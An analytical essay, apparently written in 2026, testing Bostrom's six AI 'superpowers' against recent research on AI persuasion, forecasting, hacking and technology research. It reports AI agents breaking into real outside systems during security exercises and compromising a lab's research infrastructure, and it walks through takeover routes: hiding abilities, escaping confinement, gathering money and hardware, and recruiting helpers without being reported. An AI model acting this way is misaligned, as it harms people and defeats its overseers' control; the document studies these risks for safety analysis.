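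The claim about a full superintelligence is true by definition. Bostrom writes that a "full-blown superintelligence" would greatly excel at all six tasks (p. 93), and in a later interview he similarly told Christopher Wylie that a *general* superintelligence would exceed human cognitive abilities in all fields. But the definition he settles on earlier in the book requires a system to excel in many general domains rather than all of them, so a system could meet it and still be mediocre at hacking. So someone who learns that a company has built a superintelligence still has to ask which of the six tasks it excels at.

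### Whether any one superpower requires general intelligence

Computer scientists call a problem "AI-complete" if solving it is essentially as hard as building a machine with general human-level intelligence. Bostrom writes that creating a machine with any one of the superpowers "appears to be an AI-complete problem" (p. 93). He says little at that point to support this, but an example shows why someone would believe it. Talking a finance minister into a bad decision requires knowing about politics, money, ministers' careers and much else, and a machine that knew all that could probably do many other things as well.

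People have made similar arguments before and been wrong. In 1976, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of a machine far cleverer than any human. Three years later, Douglas Hofstadter speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Bostrom quotes both (p. 263). The program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 did not have general intelligence.

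Bostrom's main example of an AI-complete problem was understanding language as well as a human adult does (p. 14). He thought that anyone who solved it would in all likelihood already have a machine that could do everything else human intelligence can do, or be a very short step from one. By 2023, language models could discuss almost any subject fluently, but they weren't reliable enough to be left in charge of a long project. Three years later, models of the same general kind can write a working compiler and do research-level mathematics. Fluency in language brought very broad abilities, as Bostrom expected, but they came unevenly, and the step he expected to be very short has taken years, unless the 2023 models never really understood language.

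Specialised systems have succeeded at well-defined parts of the six tasks. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins from their chemical sequences about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them, and biologists have since used other specialised programs to design new proteins. Bostrom retells a takeover scenario from Yudkowsky in which the AI uses its technology research superpower to solve the protein folding problem (p. 98). AlphaFold, which can't hold a conversation, did a large part of that work.

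No specialised system has come close to a whole superpower, which in technology research would mean outdoing all the world's other researchers combined. General-purpose models have the widest range of skills on Bostrom's list. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, reports persuasion experiments in which Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 were the strongest persuaders, followed by general models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. This fits Bostrom's claim but is weak evidence for it, because companies have spent far more on general models than anyone has spent on systems that only persuade.

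The record since 2014 therefore gives the claim some support for whole tasks but counts against it for many of their parts. Even if Bostrom is right about whole tasks, his claim links the six superpowers less closely than it seems to. Solving an AI-complete problem requires human-level general intelligence, whereas every superpower is far above human level. A machine with the hacking superpower might therefore have only human-level skill in the other five areas, including planning, engineering and selling.

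### Bostrom's two exceptions

Bostrom thinks a very large group of human-like minds could conceivably have the economic productivity superpower but lack the strategizing one (p. 93). Tens of billions of digital accountants, engineers and translators, each about as good as a human professional, might together earn more than the rest of the world while planning no better than the board of a good company. Every member has general intelligence, so building the group may well be an AI-complete problem, but in this example the group's size increases its output without improving its planning.

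His other example is a specialised engineering AI that has the technology research superpower but no skills in other areas (pp. 93–95). It might be very good at simulating molecules and designing tiny machines from them. A user would describe a product in general terms, such as a faster computer or a new weapon, and the AI would return a design. It might even produce a blueprint for getting from existing biotechnology to factories that assemble things atom by atom. If great skill in that one field were enough to produce an overwhelmingly superior technology, the AI would not need to be good at anything else.

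Bostrom then doubts his own example. Such an AI might need a wide range of abilities to work out what users want, predict how a design will behave in the real world, deal with unexpected faults, and obtain materials. This is a reasonable worry, but people could supply many of those abilities. An engineering firm could write the specifications, test the prototypes, report the faults and order the steel. Together, the firm and its AI might have a superpower that neither has alone.

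Whether this counts as an exception depends on the danger one has in mind. The AI's inability to order its own materials matters little if the fear is that a government might use it to build weapons, but it matters a great deal if the AI might act against its owners, since they could stop helping it.

### Whether a self-improving system could acquire the rest

Bostrom argues that a system good enough at improving itself could indirectly acquire all other intellectual abilities, because it could build new mental modules as needed, including empathy and political acumen. He therefore denies that such a system would remain the clever nerd people often picture, with plenty of book learning and no social skills. He accepts that an early version might be a little like this, because improving AI presumably requires mathematics, programming and engineering (p. 92).

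The argument depends on this claim more than on the other three. In the Cold Takes essay *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky, then director of AI strategy at the foundation Open Philanthropy, calls Bostrom's scenario the "standard" argument. In his summary, the AI researches how to build a better AI, and the work "culminates in something that has incredible other abilities". That short phrase covers how the AI gets the other five superpowers.

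The claim is plausible partly because it assumes so much. To have intelligence amplification as a superpower, a system must already be better at improving minds than everyone else on Earth combined. With enough hardware, such a system could very likely learn other skills, such as writing persuasively. A system that only helped its makers do AI research faster would be in a weaker position, because other companies would have similar systems, which might gain the other abilities at about the same time.

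Learning may also take time that greater intelligence can't save. In the comments under *Superintelligence 8*, Grace's 2014 reading-group post on this chapter, one participant argued that an AI which changed its own design might have to relearn what it knew, so it should first learn only what it needed for self-improvement and acquire its other skills after settling on a final design. The commenter did not think books would be enough to master the other superpowers in Bostrom's table, because governments and armies keep useful information from anyone they don't trust, trust grows slowly, and trial and error involves outside delays. A competing project might take off in the meantime.

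The development of language models suggests a different order. They learned rhetoric, history, programming and some psychology from the same text, long before they could do much to improve themselves. The relearning problem looks less serious if a new model can learn all this in one round of training. A modern system may need less conversion than Bostrom's nerdy machine, since it starts with moderate ability in most of the six tasks. It still has to get from moderate ability to a superpower in each, and some abilities may be much harder to improve than others.

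A better mind would not automatically have the things in the last column of the table either. If an AI redesigned itself and became the best chemist in history, it would have no more laboratories than before. It would probably be better at obtaining one, but someone would still have to sell or lend it a laboratory, or lose control of one.

### Whether a strategist could acquire the rest

Bostrom thinks that a system could also begin with strategizing. It might devise a plan that increases its intelligence, for example by becoming the system that human programmers and researchers choose to improve (p. 95). He also writes that a system could use strategizing and social manipulation together to obtain the full set of superpowers (p. 99).

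The version with both powers is more convincing because the plan he describes depends on other people. Programmers have to choose this system over others, their employers have to pay for the work, and the work has to succeed. Even a system with perfect timing might still need to persuade someone. It could do without superhuman persuasion if its owners already wanted to improve it, as AI companies usually do. But then much of the conversion comes from the owners' plans, and the system contributes by not disrupting them.

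Excellent planning doesn't guarantee success. A prisoner with the best possible escape plan may have only a one in a hundred chance of escaping if the walls are high enough. Bostrom similarly concedes in an endnote that an AI might rationally take a gamble that will probably fail (p. 277). One commenter in Grace's reading group was not sure what superhuman strategy would look like, other than superhuman skill at something more specific, and thought ordinary human strategy would be enough for most routes to power.

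Another condition is that Bostrom makes the claim about obtaining the full set while discussing a situation "where there are no competing agents" (p. 99). He thinks almost any starting point would then be enough. He suggests that humans with stone axes and fire may have been capable of eventually colonising much of the universe, had they been united, patient and careful about threats to their existence (p. 104). If so, we learn very little about superpowers from the claim, because people without any could have done the same. An AI that wanted to seize power would have opponents, so it would matter how long it took to acquire each new ability and who noticed.

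### What it costs to exchange one power for another

A commenter in Grace's reading group gave the group's most useful explanation of how one power might lead to another. Superhuman social manipulation could get human researchers to improve the AI, as could a lot of money combined with ordinary persuasive ability. The AI could get the money through hacking or economic productivity, and technology research would make it economically productive if it had a basic ability to navigate the economy. Every power on the list therefore leads to intelligence amplification, and through it to the rest.

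All these exchanges are possible in principle, and humans make most of them every day, but the commenter did not discuss what they require. In the experiments in Import AI, AI systems were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at persuading people to donate real money to Save the Children. Those donors were giving to a famous charity that they had reason to trust. An AI raising money for itself would need a story, an account to receive the payments, and donors who didn't question it closely. It could use a charity as a front, but a bank or the charity might investigate.

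Grace's readers debated a trading program that came to hold a significant share of the world's wealth. One thought this would give its owners dangerous power. Another replied that the world would shut down the stock markets before letting a single trader become so dominant, and that people would then have to buy shares in person and on paper. A third pointed out that trading might earn billions, but that getting much further would mean buying and running companies. So the program might have to stop being a narrow trader before it came near economic superpower.

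Small purchases can go almost unnoticed. Another participant pointed out that modern supply chains divide work among firms that know little about the final product. A chip factory doesn't ask what a chip is for, and a circuit board assembler needs only the specifications and the payment. An AI that paid generously in advance could get quite a lot made without anyone wondering why. This would probably work for ordinary goods, but it is less likely to work for things that governments watch, such as dangerous pathogens or weapons parts.

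Making money from technology research can be quick or very slow. A useful program can go on sale the day it is finished, but a new drug has to go through years of trials. The AI would also have to show the drug to regulators and competitors, which would reveal something about the AI's abilities. Hacking for money is faster, but the victim usually finds out and may fix the flaw before the thief can use it again.

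Persuasion may be the slowest route when the aim is political power. *slightly super persuasion will do*, a LessWrong post, suggests that an AI could pick one or more human proxies and help them take over a country. The post cites Hitler, Lenin and Bonaparte as evidence that this is possible, although its author expects an AI to find much quicker paths. Hitler became chancellor more than thirteen years after he joined his party, with a failed coup and a prison sentence in between. A better adviser might have shortened that a lot. But these examples are all people who succeeded, and a fair estimate of the odds would also count the would-be dictators whose opponents stopped them. The post also observes that society pushes back, whereas a hacker can take over a computer that was working normally a minute earlier.

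Quick exchanges thus tend to be conspicuous. An AI with years to spare and nobody looking for it could use slower, quieter ones, while an AI in a close race might have to risk discovery. The AI's position in society also matters. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* argues that AI systems would have a better chance of mobilising the resources to disempower humans if we had already given them crucial roles in the economy. For example, an AI that runs a company's payroll and orders its hardware has already been given access to resources that another system would have to steal or earn.

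### The order of events in the takeover story

Bostrom's takeover story has four phases (pp. 95–97). In the first, researchers build a "seed AI", a program that can improve itself. They do most of the work, so this phase requires no superpower. In the second, the program becomes better at designing AI than its programmers are, and each improvement makes it better at producing the next. It gains the intelligence amplification superpower and uses it to develop the other five.

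In the covert phase, the AI uses strategizing to make a long-term plan while it hides its abilities and pretends to be docile. If its makers have confined it to an isolated computer, it gets out by social manipulation or hacking. It earns or steals money to buy hardware. It also gains the means to act in the physical world by hacking into machines, persuading people to help, or paying them. When it no longer needs secrecy, it acts openly, perhaps by eliminating human opposition with a weapon it designed using its technology research superpower.

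The story requires several powers in succession, but not every power is essential. Hacking can replace persuasion when the AI escapes, and either can replace money later. Bostrom adds that the AI might gain control by hijacking political processes or existing weapons. It would then not need to invent new weapons, but this route might be slower. Self-improvement and planning have no substitutes in the story. If the AI improved quickly at engineering but remained an average liar, its programmers might catch it during the covert phase, before it could use its engineering skill.

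*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) also treats the danger as a series of steps. In one step, the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage over humanity, and in the next, it uses that advantage to cause a catastrophe. Gaining the advantage is not itself a catastrophe in this model, so someone who accepted everything Bostrom says about superpowers would still need a reason to expect the AI to use them against us.

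Yudkowsky's scenario needs fewer superpowers than Bostrom's general story. The AI designs proteins that assemble themselves into simple molecular machinery, orders the DNA for them from commercial laboratories, and gets someone to mix the contents of the vials (p. 98). The first machines build better ones. Bostrom points out that only the technology research has to be superhuman. Human-level skills are enough for the rest, since internet fraudsters are already persuasive enough and a human thought of the plan.

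This removes most of the need for conversion, but it relies very heavily on technology research. AlphaFold and its successors have made the protein design less far-fetched than it looked in 2014, but a protein with a chosen shape is still a long way from a machine that can build other machines. One of Grace's readers thought the calculations would be so expensive that another method of assembly might be cheaper. The AI would also have to get all this right with few experiments, or run many without anyone asking about them.

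Karnofsky describes how AIs could disempower humanity without superhuman ability. If AIs with roughly human skills wanted to do so, and there were about as many of them as there are of us, he thinks "we've got a civilization-level problem". No AI would have to use self-improvement to become persuasive, or persuasion to get money, because a population of that size could include hackers, engineers, negotiators and accountants from the start. The AIs would need an enormous amount of hardware, which people would presumably have built to profit from their work. They would also have to share a goal and keep working together while billions of people tried to stop them.

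## Strategizing and social manipulation

Bostrom's entries for strategizing and social manipulation combine skills, such as planning and persuasion, with results that those skills may not be enough to achieve. For example, a diplomat may understand every government at a peace conference and still fail to secure a treaty because one parliament refuses to ratify it.

An AI could have all these skills by itself, but the results also depend on people. A plan may succeed because rivals were slow to unite or allies kept their promises, and a state changes course only when many people act together. Anyone who says an AI has either superpower is therefore also predicting how well people will coordinate with it or against it.

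### Changing one person's mind

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 language models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. The average chat moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Chatting with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the chat's effect remained.

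Larger models were more persuasive, but later training could matter more than size. Using ten times as much computation in the initial training added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o with different later training differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. When this model chose the best of at least 12 drafts at each turn, a small open model became about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. A system can therefore be very persuasive, at least by 2025 standards, without being especially capable at anything else.

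Knowing personal details about a target probably matters less for manipulation than one earlier experiment suggested. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few personal details about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, the odds that the opponent would agree with it more afterward were 81% higher than in debates between two humans. Without those details, it had no clear advantage. But in far larger experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring arguments to the listener and gained only 0.4 points on average.

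Models were most persuasive when they gave people a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. They were also less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people, since one model became no more convincing when told to make things up. Accuracy may have fallen because a model that has to make more claims runs short of true ones.

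These experiments did not compare the models with human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in a similar set-up in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They offered cash prizes of up to £1,000 to the best persuaders in every human group except the random members of the public.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
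|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

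The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters, and only tied with them, when the researchers made it write about as little and as slowly as they did. Without these limits, it replied with 294 words in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The limits cut its number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. In Bostrom's terms, the AI's advantage came from speed more than quality. It may have understood its listeners better than champion debaters did, but if so, that helped it little without the extra words.

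Most of the change in opinion was temporary. Among participants who replied to a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### From an opinion to a collaborator

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether a short chat with an AI could get people to act as well as agree. They asked participants to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, with their own names and email addresses. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, a persuasive chat raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

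The conversations that changed people's opinions most did not produce the most petition signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the two effects had almost no correlation (0.05). Of eight strategies, giving people information about the issue was among the best for changing their views and the worst for getting them to sign. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but produced signatures mainly among people who already had. Social manipulation therefore includes at least two separate skills, persuading people who don't support a cause and getting supporters to act.

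Hackenburg and colleagues found that a chat with Claude raised the average donation to Save the Children by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for a chat with a canvasser. The sums were small because participants were giving away part of a £1 bonus. When participants faced a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. AI's advantage also seems to be smaller without a conversation. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), appeals written by AI raised only slightly more than appeals written by people.

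These actions required little of the participants. A collaborator in Bostrom's takeover story might have to connect a confined AI to the internet or run a laboratory for it, and keep doing so while colleagues asked questions. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence gives much advantage in such situations. They point out that being cleverer helps little when trying to get a bone from a dog or a toy from a child. The experiments are evidence against this view for short chats with adult strangers, but those strangers weren't asked to give up anything they valued much.

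However, a recruiter doesn't need to persuade the average person. Suppose one person in 100,000 would agree to help an AI with something seriously illegal. An AI that held ten million conversations, more than any human recruiter could, would find about 100 helpers. But if one person in 1,000 reported the conversation, there would also be 10,000 reports. An AI that needed secrecy would have to choose its targets carefully, ask for things that looked harmless, or find people afraid to report it. Secrecy is easier when the AI needs someone to make only one brief mistake, as in a cyberattack that depends on deceiving a single employee.

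### Moving a state or holding an alliance together

Bostrom imagines a power so far ahead of its rivals that it could use an extremely effective propaganda campaign for global unity to get other nations to disarm (p. 89). Suppose the campaign convinced four out of five people in every country. Each government would still have a reason to keep its weapons until the others had given theirs up, and the unconvinced fifth might include the generals. The countries would need inspections, a timetable and some way to punish cheating. Persuasion could help them agree on these arrangements, but someone would still have to make them work.

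In the experiments, nobody argued for the other side. In an election both sides campaign, and if both used the same models, their efforts might largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power might then go to the companies that supply the models, because they can decide which positions a model will argue for. Such a company would have great influence over politics, but this influence would come from its control over the models as well as from their eloquence.

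Alliances depend even more on trust, because each member has to believe that the others will keep their promises when doing so requires sacrifice. Potential allies might find it hard to believe an AI known for talking anyone into anything. There is little sign of such distrust so far, since earlier research found that labelling a message as AI-generated didn't make it less persuasive. That evidence may not apply to alliances, though, because agreeing with a message is much less risky than relying on its author to send troops.

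The idea of social manipulation as a superpower depends on the assumption that skill at persuading individuals will give an AI lasting influence over organised groups, even while other people try to win them back. There is already strong evidence that AI systems can persuade individuals, at least in text conversations with strangers. To test whether this skill leads to lasting influence, researchers could have AI systems recruit people for something demanding, such as a year of weekly volunteering, while friends and rival organisations remained free to talk them out of it. If newer models kept getting better at changing opinions in a chat but recruited no more lasting volunteers than older ones, that would be evidence against the assumption.

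### How well AI can forecast

A planner needs to know what is likely to happen, and AI systems have almost caught up with the best human forecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals won by about 20 points per question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a margin of 0.26 points for summer 2026, far too small to rule out luck. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of the ten best, losing to the professionals by 12 points.

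ForecastBench, another test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the comparison uses human forecasts from 2024, which have not been updated since. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, but the Institute also acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for the difference in dates becomes less reliable over time.

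Another problem with the ForecastBench questions that come from prediction markets is that forecasters see the current market price before they answer. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that none of 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters, had demonstrably beaten that price. If a forecaster could do about as well by copying the price, a tie on these questions is weak evidence of who has the better judgement. The Metaculus result is better evidence because the professionals competed in the same season as the bots.

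Speed seems to explain much of the improvement in forecasting, as it does in persuasion. De Neufville had argued a year before *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that the best models could not compete with the best humans. He still thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than a human's, but he now believes judgement matters less than he used to think, because human forecasters often rely on it when they don't have time for a proper analysis. A language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. He works with an AI forecasting company, whose system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question.

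A planner also needs to know how its own actions would change what happens. A mayor who wants to reduce traffic, for example, needs to know how much a new tram line would reduce it, not just that traffic will increase. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions about a year ago. The experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement but think AI is still worse than top superforecasters at these questions.

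Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose cities with tram lines have more traffic. The trams may not have caused it, since cities are more likely to build them where traffic is already bad. An AI could try to separate the causes by making forecasts for a thousand combinations of circumstances, which would be far too much work for a human team. Nobody has yet shown how well this works. To find out, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

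Any plan to gain power through AI would depend on AI progress, which has been especially hard to predict. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open math problems that included the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year.

### Whether planning has a low ceiling

Barak and Edelman argue that greater intelligence brings little advantage in long-range planning because the world is too unpredictable. A sophisticated weather model predicts the next few days much better than a simple rule does, but for a date a year away, neither can do much better than give the usual weather for the season. They expect the futures of companies and countries to be similarly hard to predict, because they depend on so many unpredictable people. On this view, a machine could be brilliant at engineering but have little advantage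 in running a company.

As evidence, the paper cites Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6. If leadership depended mainly on processing information well, leaders should have had some of the highest scores in the country.

This is weak evidence about machines. Voters and company boards choose leaders partly for their charm and connections, and the scores do not measure how well anyone did the job. The chief executives of large companies also scored higher than those of the smallest ones, who were only about 0.4 above average. Intelligence may therefore help chief executives do their jobs, or large companies may just be able to afford cleverer people.

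Barak and Edelman argue more persuasively that an AI trying to take over would face people with powerful AI tools of their own. They imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. The second firm would have almost all the same abilities, as long as people can judge the AI's work on its merits. Barak and Edelman call such work "short-term", however long it takes. A compiler that took agents two weeks would qualify because tests can show whether it works, but a ten-year business strategy would not, because nobody can be confident it is good until the ten years are over.

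Chess gives a reason to doubt this argument, as they acknowledge in a footnote. Human players working with chess programs used to beat programs playing alone. No major tournaments for such teams seem to have been held since the programs improved sharply a few years ago, presumably because the humans no longer had anything to add. A human chief executive might likewise end up doing little but approve the AI's suggestions, and act more slowly than a rival that didn't wait for approval. But chess has fixed rules and quick results, so it is easier to learn whose advice to trust in chess than in business.

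One reader of their essay replied that an AI needs only one long-range strategy that gives it a significant advantage, so they would have to show that no such strategy exists. But the AI would also have to recognise that strategy in advance among many that look equally promising, which they argue is very difficult.

A better reply is that a strategist only has to do better than its opponents. Good poker players reliably take money from bad ones, even though they cannot predict the next card. If an AI has a 55% chance of winning each of a series of equal, independent contests, it has about an 82% chance of winning more than it loses over 100 contests, and a more than 99.9% chance over 1,000. It also doesn't need to plan years ahead if it can notice changes and revise its plans faster than anyone else. A company that adjusts its prices every hour can beat one that adjusts them every month,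 even if neither knows what will happen next year.

A better strategist's advantage is much less reliable when a single defeat can end the attempt. If an AI had to take ten dangerous steps, with a 90% chance of avoiding discovery at each, it would complete all ten only about 35% of the time. Unpredictability favours a better strategist that can survive frequent losses, as a trading firm can when it makes thousands of small bets. But it makes a secret attempt to seize power much riskier, because the first serious mistake may end the attempt.

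The board game Diplomacy tests planning and persuasion together. Seven players negotiate in private, make promises that nobody can enforce, and then move their armies at the same time. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero played 40 games anonymously in an online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024) reports two dozen later games between Cicero and humans, in which Cicero won through better tactics but was still limited at deceiving and persuading people. Cicero was thus better at strategy than at social manipulation, whereas the models in the persuasion experiments could change people's opinions without having to plan a campaign.

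The assumption behind a strategizing superpower is that better forecasts and plans will let an AI keep beating opponents who also have good AI advice. A fair test would resemble Barak and Edelman's example of two firms. In a game such as Freeciv, an AI could play against teams of humans who had equally capable AI advisers but made the final decisions themselves. Researchers could then make the games longer and add more players who were free to form alliances. If the AI's advantage disappeared with these changes, that would be evidence against the assumption.

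## Hacking, technology research, economic productivity and self-improvement

Strategists and persuaders depend on other people's trust and promises. Bostrom's other four superpowers also require things a mind can't supply for itself, but these are more often computers, laboratories, customers or an owner's permission. These four superpowers are also easier to measure, since researchers can count the systems a model broke into or the tasks it finished. But most of these counts measure skill more than the strategic results on Bostrom's list.

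### Hacking

The evidence on hacking is unusually direct, because in several tests AI models broke into real organisations by mistake. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered outside systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model was told to retrieve hidden text from a practice machine and that it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left it connected. One model attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security firm's database.

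In every run, a single copy of a model worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours, and none tried to coordinate with other agents, so this much hacking doesn't require many copies or good organisation. The models also didn't seem to be seeking power. They kept trying to finish the exercise, and Anthropic concluded that they had explained away evidence that the internet was real. When Anthropic later had a monitoring system review the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. Bostrom imagines a confined AI talking its way past human gatekeepers, but a model may get past an AI gatekeeper without trying to deceive anyone.

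These incidents are weak evidence about escape, because nobody had put barriers in place to prevent it. A case at OpenAI is closer to Bostrom's story. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company discovered in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training and restored it with many more restrictions. An AI that escapes confinement thus still has to keep its owners from noticing, or from being able to switch the machines off.

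An intruder also has to find something worth taking. Mythos 5 could read a security firm's database, but when it needed to make a small payment, it looked for money, failed to get any and found a free alternative.

People have also deliberately used AI for hacking. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A supplier can cut off customers like these, but they can switch to other models. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the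 attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen.

This resembles speed superintelligence more than Bostrom's other two forms, collective and quality. Lower costs also increase the number of attackers, but a thousand criminals with better tools are not a collective superintelligence, because they don't share a goal or pool what they learn. Higher-quality intelligence would produce attacks that defenders had never thought of, but the agency could count only the attacks that somebody noticed, and novel ones might be harder to notice.

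Speed and numbers are very effective against careless victims. If an attack works on one organisation in a thousand, a criminal who can afford 10,000 attempts will get into about ten. If AI makes each attempt ten times cheaper, the same budget will get him into about a hundred, with no increase in skill. But repeating the attack won't help against a well-defended organisation that can stop it every time. This matters more for Bostrom's AI, which has to get out of one particular computer or into one particular army's robots, than for a thief who doesn't much mind whom he robs.

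Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do, but they then have to repair those flaws. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) warns that models now find more bugs than the usual human procedures can easily handle. Even after a software supplier fixes a flaw, a hospital may lose its records through it weeks later because nobody installed the update. The damage an AI hacker can do therefore depends partly on how quickly organisations fix flaws and install updates.

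### Technology research

Most of the results Bostrom expects from the technology research superpower are physical, but some of the best recent AI research needed no equipment except computers.

One example is the attack on HAWK, a method for producing digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message comes from the person who claims to have sent it. Its designers, who included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch research institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, meant it to withstand future quantum computers (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026). HAWK was a candidate for a United States standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its researchers, working with Claude Mythos Preview, had found a much better attack on it in about 60 hours, at a cost of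 roughly $100,000.

For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break. Doubling the key size would have restored the lost security but removed much of HAWK's appeal. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, PostQuantum.com reported.

Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would make such an attack possible, but they had not established whether anyone could find one in HAWK. Two copies of the model worked on the idea. One soon rejected it as unworkable, but the other made it work, and they agreed after exchanging messages. The human in charge was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave project management advice. If the copies always made the same mistakes, both would have dropped the idea, so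 copying seems to have left enough variety to be useful here.

The model could also check its attack by running it and seeing whether it recovered the key. Anthropic's other result from the same announcement could not be checked this way. It was an attack on a weakened version of AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's data. Claude took about a week to find the attack, which is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one but still far too slow for anybody to carry out. People therefore had to check the reasoning behind it, and two researchers, who were not cryptographers, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

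OpenAI had a similar problem in October, when it released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. A day later it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Mathematics can therefore also be slow to check, unless someone has written the argument in a form that a computer can verify, as Alpöge and Claude did with their November proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

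Experiments are usually slower still. Suppose a researcher has to test 200 ideas before one works. The testing takes about 33 hours if each test takes a computer ten minutes, but more than seven and a half years if each takes two weeks in a laboratory. A laboratory that could run 50 tests at once would finish in eight weeks, but only if the researcher didn't need the results of one batch to design the next. It would also need 50 sets of equipment and people to look after them. A very clever researcher might need only 20 tests, but with one laboratory bench, that would still take 40 weeks.

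Laboratory experiments also give less definite results than running a program does. A faulty program usually fails the same way each time, so its author can track down the mistake. When a cell culture dies, the idea being tested may have been wrong, or someone may have set the incubator too warm.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 novices working in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is not surprising if the tasks depend partly on manual skill, which takes practice as well as a good explanation.

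The contrast between this trial and HAWK exaggerates how far laboratory research lags. The models in the trial were about a year older. The novices were also trying to carry out established procedures, while Claude was looking for something new with a computer scientist in charge. A trial of 153 people also can't rule out a modest benefit. A fairer comparison would give the same current model an unsolved problem in cryptography and one in biology, with skilled technicians to carry out its instructions. If the biology took much longer even though the model's ideas were just as good, the delay would come from the laboratory work.

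Computers can sometimes replace experiments. AlphaFold takes minutes to predict a protein's structure, which used to take a laboratory months or years to measure. But it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades working out, and fields without such data would have to collect it first.

An AI of a given ability should therefore make discoveries sooner in software, cryptography and mathematics than in medicine or weapons engineering. Some of those early discoveries would also help with hacking, another of the superpowers. For example, finding a new attack on a cipher is technology research, but a thief can use the attack without building anything.

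### Economic productivity

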